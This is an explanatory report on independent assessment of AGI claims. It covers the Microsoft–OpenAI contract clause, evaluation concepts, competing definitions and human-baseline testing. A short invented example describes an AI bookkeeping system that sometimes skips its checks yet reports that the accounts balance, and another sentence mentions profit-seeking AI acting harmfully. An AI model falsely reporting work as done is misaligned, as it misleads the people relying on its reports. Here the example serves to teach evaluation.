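# External evaluation of artificial general intelligence: what independent assessors can measure and how to staff the work

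## What an external AGI assessment is, and the contract that once required one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, human-level ability, though people disagree about exactly what that takes. In an external AGI assessment, people who neither built nor sell a particular AI system (the assessors) judge whether it has reached that level, or how close it comes. The company that built the system is the developer.

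From 2019, a contract between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor, tied valuable commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. From October 2025 to April 2026, the contract also called for a panel of outside experts to confirm that AGI had arrived. It is the most prominent contract to have given outside experts that role.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Before the deal, OpenAI had described AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is adequate for a statement of principles, but as a test it doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", which humans the system has to outperform, or who makes the comparison.

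Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following year, becoming its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any technology it developed short of AGI (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that licensing some of this earlier technology would pay for the work on AGI itself. The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI marked the limit of Microsoft's commercial licence, and the contract defines it in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

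Under the earlier terms, OpenAI decided when it had reached AGI. GeekWire reports from court filings that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would pick a strong model and declare AGI early.

A 2023 agreement seems to have added a profit threshold. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). There was a maximum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit condition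 was added to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both.

A profit figure is easier to check than the charter's sentence, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from an AI that does one lucrative thing well, while an AI that outdid people at most work might earn very little if rivals sold the same thing for less. The check would also have required a forecast, because the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate the profits. The test did offer Microsoft a delay, because OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, expected no annual profit before 2029.

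In October 2025, OpenAI announced that once it declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Confirmation by the panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran to 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud's exclusive role in selling access to OpenAI's models, also lasted only until AGI. Microsoft would have kept its basic licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found.

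Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) puts the revenue share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which GeekWire gives as more than $20 billion for 2025. If that percentage applied to all of it, the revenue share alone would have made a positive verdict worth more than $4 billion a year to OpenAI. The panel could take up the matter only after OpenAI had declared AGI, at least under the terms OpenAI announced.

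The two companies did not disclose who would sit on this panel, what criteria it would apply or how they would select its members. Within days, *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* raised the question of who would choose the experts. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the panel was announced, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports his remark alongside the billions at stake.

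The arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to 2032 but loses exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is gone. They are interpreting a summary rather than the contract, but their reading is persuasive because, with the payments fixed and the exclusivity gone, a panel would have had little left to decide. In September 2026, when people were claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the clause had been gone for five months.

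### What the panel would have had to settle

Anyone who sets up an external assessment has to decide which definition to use, which system to judge, which tests to run, whom to appoint, who pays and who publishes. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in January 2026 and the panel had met.

The panel would first have needed a definition of AGI. Many exist, but the public record points to two it might have used, the charter's wording and the profit test. It would then have had to identify the system it was judging. Under the October terms, OpenAI's research intellectual property included models meant only for internal use, so that system might have been one no customer had ever used. In that case the panel would have depended on OpenAI for all access to it.

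Choosing the tests would have been harder. Nobody can test a system on most economically valuable work, so somebody has to draw a sample of that work and set a pass mark, preferably before seeing any scores. The sample determines which assessors are needed, because a panel of machine-learning researchers would understand the model but might know nothing about how a good nurse or surveyor spends the day.

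Both companies had a financial stake in the panel's verdict. OpenAI stood to gain if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached, while Microsoft stood to lose its revenue share and its exclusivity, though it also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. If either company had paid for the panel or picked its members alone, the other would have had grounds to reject a verdict it didn't like. A private ruling would have been enough to settle the matter between the two companies, but investors, governments and everyone else would have had no way to check how the panel reached it.

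### The basic concepts

One invented example can introduce the terms assessors use. An assessor wants to know whether an AI can do a bookkeeper's work.

The *model* is the trained network, which takes in and produces text or images. It cannot open a file by itself. A *system* is a model together with the instructions, memory, tools and software it runs with. In this case, the system is the model, a spreadsheet program, a folder of receipts and a standing instruction to flag anything odd. The same model with worse tools is a different system, and it may fail where the first one passed.

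A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, an assessor might write 200 months of accounts for imaginary small companies, plant errors in each month, and award a point for every month in which the system finds them all. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to these tasks and controls what it can see, remember and use. One harness might give the model the receipts one at a time and keep no notes between them, while another lets it search the whole folder. The same model might score twenty points higher with the second harness, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

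If the assessor puts all 200 months online, the developer may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and part of the model's score will then reflect memory. To prevent this, an assessor can use a *held-out test*, whose items it keeps from developers. Here the assessor might publish twenty months as samples and keep the other 180 private.

Suppose the system scores 70%. Whether that is good depends on the *human baseline*, the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Forty working bookkeepers with three hours and the same spreadsheet might average 75%, while forty students with twenty minutes might average 30%. A headline about "human-level" bookkeeping could be based on a comparison with either group. The charter's phrase "outperform humans" also doesn't specify which humans or under what conditions.

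*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the assessor had used multiple-choice questions on tax rules instead of the accounts, a high score would have shown knowledge of the rules, but possibly no skill in spotting a missing invoice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives examples from real evaluations. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a biological weapon or knowledge of general microbiology. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text, may test real hacking ability or only a knack for puzzles. The problem is worse for assessors of AGI, because they are trying to measure a general ability with tests that can each cover only particular tasks.

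*Elicitation* is the effort to get a system to perform as well as it can. With a one-line instruction, the bookkeeping system finds all the errors in half of the months. After the assessor adds a worked example and tells it to check each total twice, it reaches 70%. Both scores are accurate, but the second is closer to what the system can do, and a third attempt might do better still. A low score can therefore mean that the system lacks the ability or that nobody tried hard enough to elicit it, an ambiguity that a high score on a sound, held-out test doesn't have. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders who rerun a developer's evaluations sometimes find that slight changes in a prompt's wording change the results, and that models give varying answers even when nothing changes.

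What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do. The bookkeeping system finds an error when asked to look for it, but when left alone with a month of receipts, it may skip the check one time in five and report that everything balances. An employer would want to know both. Claims about AGI mostly concern what a system can do, but the charter's wording arguably covers what it tends to do as well, since a system that can do a job but often doesn't hardly outperforms humans at it.

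### General ability and specific dangers

Most outside evaluators now test for specific dangers rather than general ability, for instance whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards hold up against attackers. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend), but not general intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum's guide to third-party assessment explicitly excludes "general model performance evaluations". Even Microsoft, which recently had a contractual stake in an AGI verdict, now asks for outside testing on other grounds. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced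 models before release, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

A danger test starts from a harm and works back to the skill that the harm requires. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, experts first identify the bottleneck in developing a biological weapon, and an outside assessor then checks whether the questions about laboratory protocols test for that bottleneck. One alarming result on such a test can be reason enough to act, but establishing general ability takes more than one result. Whether a single failure rules out general ability depends on how it is defined.

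Mistakes also have different consequences. A danger tester will usually prefer to overestimate a model than to underestimate it, but an AGI assessor can do serious harm either way. Under the October 2025 terms, a mistaken yes would have cost Microsoft dearly, and a mistaken no would have kept OpenAI paying. The developer's incentives differ too. It would like a model to score low on weapons tests if it hopes to release the model, but high on everything if it hopes to declare AGI. An assessor who relies on the developer's help with elicitation should expect too little help in the first case and perhaps a great deal in the second.

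Methods do carry over from one kind of work to the other. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning, from robustness assessment, in which they apply their own methods. OpenAI's panel was to "verify" a declaration, which sounds like confirmation. The experts might have checked whether OpenAI's results supported the claim without running any tests themselves. Such a review takes few resources and can expose a bad argument, but the Forum concedes that it cannot catch faults that appear only when the tests are run. Independent testing would have required staff, access to the model and human volunteers for the comparison. OpenAI and Microsoft never said publicly which they intended, and they would have had few assessors to choose from for independent testing. Even for danger testing, the Forum finds few organisations able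 to do rigorous and secure work, and no technical standards for comparing different assessors' results.

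## Choosing a definition of general intelligence that can be tested

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology, and a group of AI researchers arrived at it independently a few years later. Many definitions have appeared since. Most were meant to set a research goal or settle an argument, so an assessor usually has to fill gaps in a definition before testing a system against it.

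### What a definition has to specify

Assessors can test a system against a definition of general intelligence if the definition specifies evidence that outsiders can observe, the people to compare the system with, the range of tasks, and a threshold that the assessors set before they see any results.

Assessors need observable evidence, so they can't use definitions that depend on consciousness or on a system's inner workings. Gubrud's definition called for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which is partly a claim about machinery. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argue in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023) that a definition should concern what a system can do. Scientists have no agreed way to establish whether a machine is conscious, and language models became useful without learning as people do.

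The comparison group matters because the same score can be higher than one group's and lower than another's, as in the bookkeeping example. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers don't fill most jobs with people picked at random. The range of tasks also matters, because a system that can do any desk job may be unable to do a physical task such as making a sandwich.

A threshold needs a success rate as well as a level of difficulty. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if the required success rate is 50%, but only on tasks of 70 minutes if it is 80%.

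Assessors should fix the threshold early because people move it in both directions. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance so that machines still fell short of it, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. The AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

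### Outperforming people at paid work

The standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. It is useful to an assessor because it concerns results and because economic value helps in deciding which tasks matter. Morris and colleagues credit it with both advantages, but they also find gaps. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. A system may also be capable of a job that law or custom keeps it out of, so counting the jobs it has taken over would understate its ability.

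The word "most" is harder to interpret, because an assessor could count tasks, jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people at 60% of the tasks in every occupation, but could not carry out any occupation unaided, would outperform them at most tasks but no jobs. Todd reads the charter strictly, to mean that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job. Morris and colleagues equate the charter's definition with performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, although the charter mentions no percentile.

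The charter doesn't mention physical work either. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. But physical work such as plumbing is economically valuable, so an assessor who leaves it out is testing a different definition from the one in the charter.

An exact threshold alone would not fix the definition. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing for what he called "artificial capable intelligence" by giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can make $1 million within several months. Anyone could check the result, but the test covers only a narrow part of economic life, and a system that pursues profit alone may do so in harmful ways.

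### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify AI systems by performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At each level, a system is either narrow or general, meaning that it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI is closest to what many earlier authors meant by "AGI".

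The scheme is unusually clear that the comparison group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent and literate in English. This standard is higher than it sounds because the median translator and the median programmer are different people, so a system that equals the median practitioner in most fields can do more than any individual.

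Morris and colleagues leave the range of tasks open, deliberately proposing no benchmark. They also decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people who are generally intelligent also fail at some things. Elsewhere they write that to deny a system a given level, a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, that would let a few failures outweigh any number of passes. An assessor who adopts the levels has to choose one of these rules and set a numerical threshold for it.

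They do settle whether a system must be in use to qualify, which the charter leaves open. It only has to demonstrate that it can perform the tasks. They also want the tasks to resemble things people value in real life, even when those are harder to score than a multiple-choice test.

### Matching a well-educated adult

Another approach uses one person as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper explicitly rejects a comparison with the combined skills of all educated people, and its definition leaves out physical abilities and specialised professional know-how.

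The range of tasks comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight them equally. A score of 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57%.

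On paper, this definition meets all four requirements, and no other major definition has such an explicit threshold. Its weakness is that the total score reveals little about the gaps in a system's abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a later system could reach 90% with the same zero. That system would still fall short of AGI, but "90% of the way" would be a badly misleading description of an assistant that forgets every customer it deals with. Todd also suspects that some necessary abilities are too hard to turn into a benchmark, so even a score of 100% might not be enough.

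Comparing a system with a "well-educated adult" also requires a sample of real people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say existing efforts lack robust human comparisons. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school. Their ten faculties differ somewhat from the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, and include attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking as separate faculties.

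Burnell and colleagues also avoid a single verdict. They would report a cognitive profile, which compares the system with people on each of ten faculties. They write that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. That is scientifically sensible, but anyone deciding whether a contract clause applies would still need a rule for turning the profile into a yes or no.

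### Learning new skills and adapting

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzles for testing AI, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program's skill after millions of games is little evidence of how well it would play a game it had never seen. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. His organisation, ARC Prize, correspondingly defines AGI as a system that can learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

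This definition includes a comparison group and a threshold. An assessor can give people and a system the same unfamiliar task and count how many actions each needs, as ARC Prize does with the game-like environments of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But efficiency can also be measured in examples, time or electricity, and a system may beat people on one measure and lose on another. Correcting for prior knowledge is even harder, because the assessor would have to know what was in the training data, which usually only the developer knows, and decide how much to adjust for a human volunteer's decades of everyday experience.

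Pei Wang, who took part in the discussions that produced the name AGI, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system has limited memory and computing power, must respond in real time and may face tasks nobody prepared it for. Under this definition, a machine that tries every possible answer shows little intelligence, however often it succeeds. AGI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett also sees intelligence as adaptation, and AGI as an artificial scientist.

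An assessor could observe adaptation by fixing a system's memory and energy budget, changing the rules of a task without warning and seeing how well the system recovers. But Wang's definition describes a quality that comes in degrees, and it includes no comparison group, list of tasks or threshold. Bennett's artificial scientist suggests a standard, but doesn't specify how good a scientist the system would have to be. In either case, the assessors would be writing most of the definition themselves.

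### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI to his fellow researchers in 2001, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without a human comparison altogether. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, the person or machine under test. Formally, it is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most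 1.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of less than a millionth. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Σ (sigma) adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the limit. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

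The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low because it can only play chess. It ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

But no assessor can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could use it to go through all strings of ones and zeros in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would itself be a description of the string, which contradicts the string having no description under a million bits. In practice, an assessor who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500, but generally cannot rule out a shorter one. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments, each of which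 may go on forever.

Υ also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but in Υ those bits are in an exponent, so a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much damage this can do. They described an environment in which an agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. They gave this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action. With similar constructions, they showed that every computable agent, including one that does nothing, can come as close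 as you like to the top score. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no successful way to identify a natural one.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that simple environments dominate the score even though almost all environments are complex. An assessor would also lack a threshold, because nobody knows a person's Υ. Legg and Joel Veness conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. A practical test would have to run an agent through a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results, as Legg and Hutter suggested in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007).

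Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed such a test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. An examiner can stop it at any time, and the estimate improves the longer it runs. They chose environments that separate good agents from bad ones, which excludes purely random environments, for instance. The test begins with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance, and the score reflects how far the subject gets.

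People and some standard learning programs did the same exercises in a simplified prototype of an intelligence test, and the people did not clearly do better. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) give several explanations, including that the prototype did not adapt its difficulty and used only simple patterns. They conclude that it did not measure intelligence properly. That conclusion was safe at the time because everybody knew the programs were less intelligent than the people. An assessor who got the same result today would find it much harder to tell whether the test was flawed or the system was as intelligent as people.

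### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that existing language models have human-level general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and remove demands that they think nobody would make of a person. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that general intelligence in their sense does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.

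They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say that the best models had met the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar claim for earlier models in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if a model's answers are often wrong.

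Chen and his co-authors decline to set a threshold for general intelligence. "Any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", they write in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and they add that we can recognise clear cases without one. That is true of many useful concepts, including baldness, but an assessor can't use this definition until somebody supplies a measurable threshold.

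Some of the critics say the argument gets the definition wrong. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus hold that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks, which developers can train for, doesn't establish it. They cite a comparison in which language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings but used different criteria. When evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently. Some of the paper's examples of AI's limits are out of date. It says that models struggle with long tasks, for instance, but Huxiu describes Astra working on its own for days. The point about evidence still holds, because a test in which every question has a clear answer would miss overconfidence on questions where the evidence is thin.

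Others reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) says the *Nature* argument rests on functionalism, the view that what matters about a mind is what it does. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old counterexample, a gigantic look-up table that could in principle give the right reply to every typed message without being intelligent. This is a strong objection to equating intelligence with behaviour, but it matters less for an assessor, because no such table could exist in practice and new questions will expose any smaller one. Milder versions of the counterexample do exist, though. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall a small program from 2003 that scored relatively well on many IQ tests.

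The sharpest practical disagreement is over whether learning speed counts as part of intelligence. In reply to the objection that models need vast amounts of data, Chen and his co-authors compare two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. On Chollet's definition, an assessor should measure how fast they learned. An employer filling a job that never changes could side with Chen, but if the work changes every month, a slow learner will soon do it badly.

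### One system under every definition

A hypothetical system does expert work in many fields but retains little of what it learns. An assessor has compiled a single file of evidence by comparing the system with professionals on a sample of computer-based work and with people on cognitive tests, unfamiliar games and sudden rule changes. All the results in the table are invented, as is the assumption that computer-based work accounts for half of all wages.

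| Definition, with the assessor's additions | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, computer-based work only | Outperforms professionals at 61% of this work, measured by wages | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter, all paid work | The same result, which is about 31% of all wages | Not AGI |
| Levels of AGI, pass mark of 85% | Reaches the median skilled adult on 88% of tasks | Competent AGI |
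| Levels of AGI, pass mark of 90% | The same 88% | Not Competent AGI |
| Well-educated adult | Scores 93%, losing seven points for long-term memory storage | Not AGI |
| Learning as efficiently as people | Needs four times as many actions as the median person in new games | Not AGI |
| Adaptation with limited resources | Recovers from three rule changes in ten; most people recover from eight | No threshold; not AGI if people set it |
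| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate Υ | No verdict |
| The *Nature* argument | Expert-level work in many fields | AGI |

The charter and the levels can each give either verdict, depending on an assumption or pass mark that the assessor had to supply. Whoever supplies it after seeing the 88% is in effect choosing the verdict. The document that commissions an assessment should therefore state any such assumption or pass mark along with the definition.

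The definition should suit the decision that depends on it. A definition based on paid work is reasonable for a contract about who profits from automation, despite the gaps in the charter's wording. Finding out whether a system could cope with tasks nobody has thought of yet requires a definition based on learning. For a general comparison with human minds, the definition based on a well-educated adult needs the fewest additions.

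### The case against AGI as a target

Some researchers see results like these as a reason to drop the term. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They also said it encourages bad science, because the target is too vague for anyone to tell what would count against a claim about it, and makes choices about values look like technical ones. They recommended that researchers pursue several specific goals instead.

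The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that long-term scientific study, not media debates or lawsuits, will settle what AGI means. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do, and how to measure machine cognition better. If AI does differ from people in this way, a test built for people may mislead when a machine takes it. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* goes further and treats human intelligence as something people achieve together and through their bodies, which would make a single adult at a desk a poor standard for comparison.

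Some targets are more precise. Todd suggests asking whether AI can automate AI research, or whether it can do most economically important remote work at no more than the cost of a skilled person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that could replace the entire software engineering staff of a project to build AGI. An assessor would still need to choose tasks and thresholds, but these definitions would narrow the choice.

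The main reply to critics of the term "AGI" is that people already use it where it has consequences. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars depended on it for years, and politicians and investors will keep hearing claims that AGI has arrived. If careful assessors refuse to evaluate those claims, less careful ones will. However, the contract also supports the critics, because the two companies eventually dropped the AGI condition.

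An assessor can accept much of the criticism and still take the job. The commission may have to use the term "AGI", but the assessor can report what they measured, for example that a system matches the median skilled adult on 88% of the tasks in a published list and cannot retain new information for a week. Readers who define AGI differently can then apply their own threshold to the same evidence.

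## Testing cognitive abilities against a human sample

An intelligence test gives one person many short tasks. Repeating seven digits correctly means little by itself, so psychologists first give a new test to a large sample of people and then report each later score as a position within that sample. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample is at the 84th percentile.

Two groups of researchers have adapted this method to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of abilities from psychology and set pass marks for each. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed giving people and AI systems the same tasks and comparing their scores.

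### The theory behind the list of abilities

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among scores on many tests.

Suppose 1,000 people take six tests. Those with large vocabularies also tend to do well on history and geography, while those who are good at mentally rotating shapes also tend to do well on mazes and paper folding. If the correlations within each set of three tests are stronger than those between the sets, factor analysis can summarise the six scores as two abilities, roughly verbal knowledge and visual processing. If people who do well on one set still tend to do fairly well on the other, the analyst can add a more general ability above both.

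The theory has the same structure, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for the way out, at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, publishers have revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests in line with the theory since the late 1990s. They call it the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite papers that challenge it.

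Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. Nearly every adult can count the chairs in a room or recall this morning's conversation, so psychologists have little reason to include these tasks in a test designed to rank adults. A machine might fail at both, so an assessor who uses a human test has to add easy tasks like these.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of their ten abilities into smaller parts. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history, and culture, each worth 2% of the total score. For science, the system can take Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. The top grade of 5 in physics, chemistry or biology earns 1%, and a 5 in a second of these subjects earns another 1%. A third adds nothing, because the aim is to test for reasonable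 knowledge of science rather than mastery of all of it.

Other pass marks come from existing AI benchmarks. A system earns the full 2% for arithmetic if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, provided it hasn't memorised the answers and still succeeds when the wording changes. For writing, it needs at least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from an American graduate admissions test. The rules on tools vary from part to part. For example, a system may not use a calculator for arithmetic, but it may search the internet for current affairs.

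Some parts have no numerical pass mark, only a description and examples, so the grader has to judge whether the system can do that kind of task, and two careful graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and invite people to make their own estimates. An external assessor would do better to have at least two people grade the system separately and to publish their disagreements.

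These are the scores they gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
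| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name a colour as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
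| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. An assessor could grade a newer system from the published descriptions, but would need new test items because developers have been able to read the examples since 2025.

Most of the pass marks in the knowledge, literacy and mathematics tests are fixed scores, so they don't show how a well-educated adult would do. The exam grades come closest to a human comparison, since a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who took the exam. But those people chose to take it, and most were teenagers who had just spent a year on the subject. Many well-educated 45-year-olds would do badly on the chemistry exam. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100%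 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. Their threshold for AGI is therefore higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues start from ten faculties, which they drew from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
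- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these abilities. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but it would be measured on every task.

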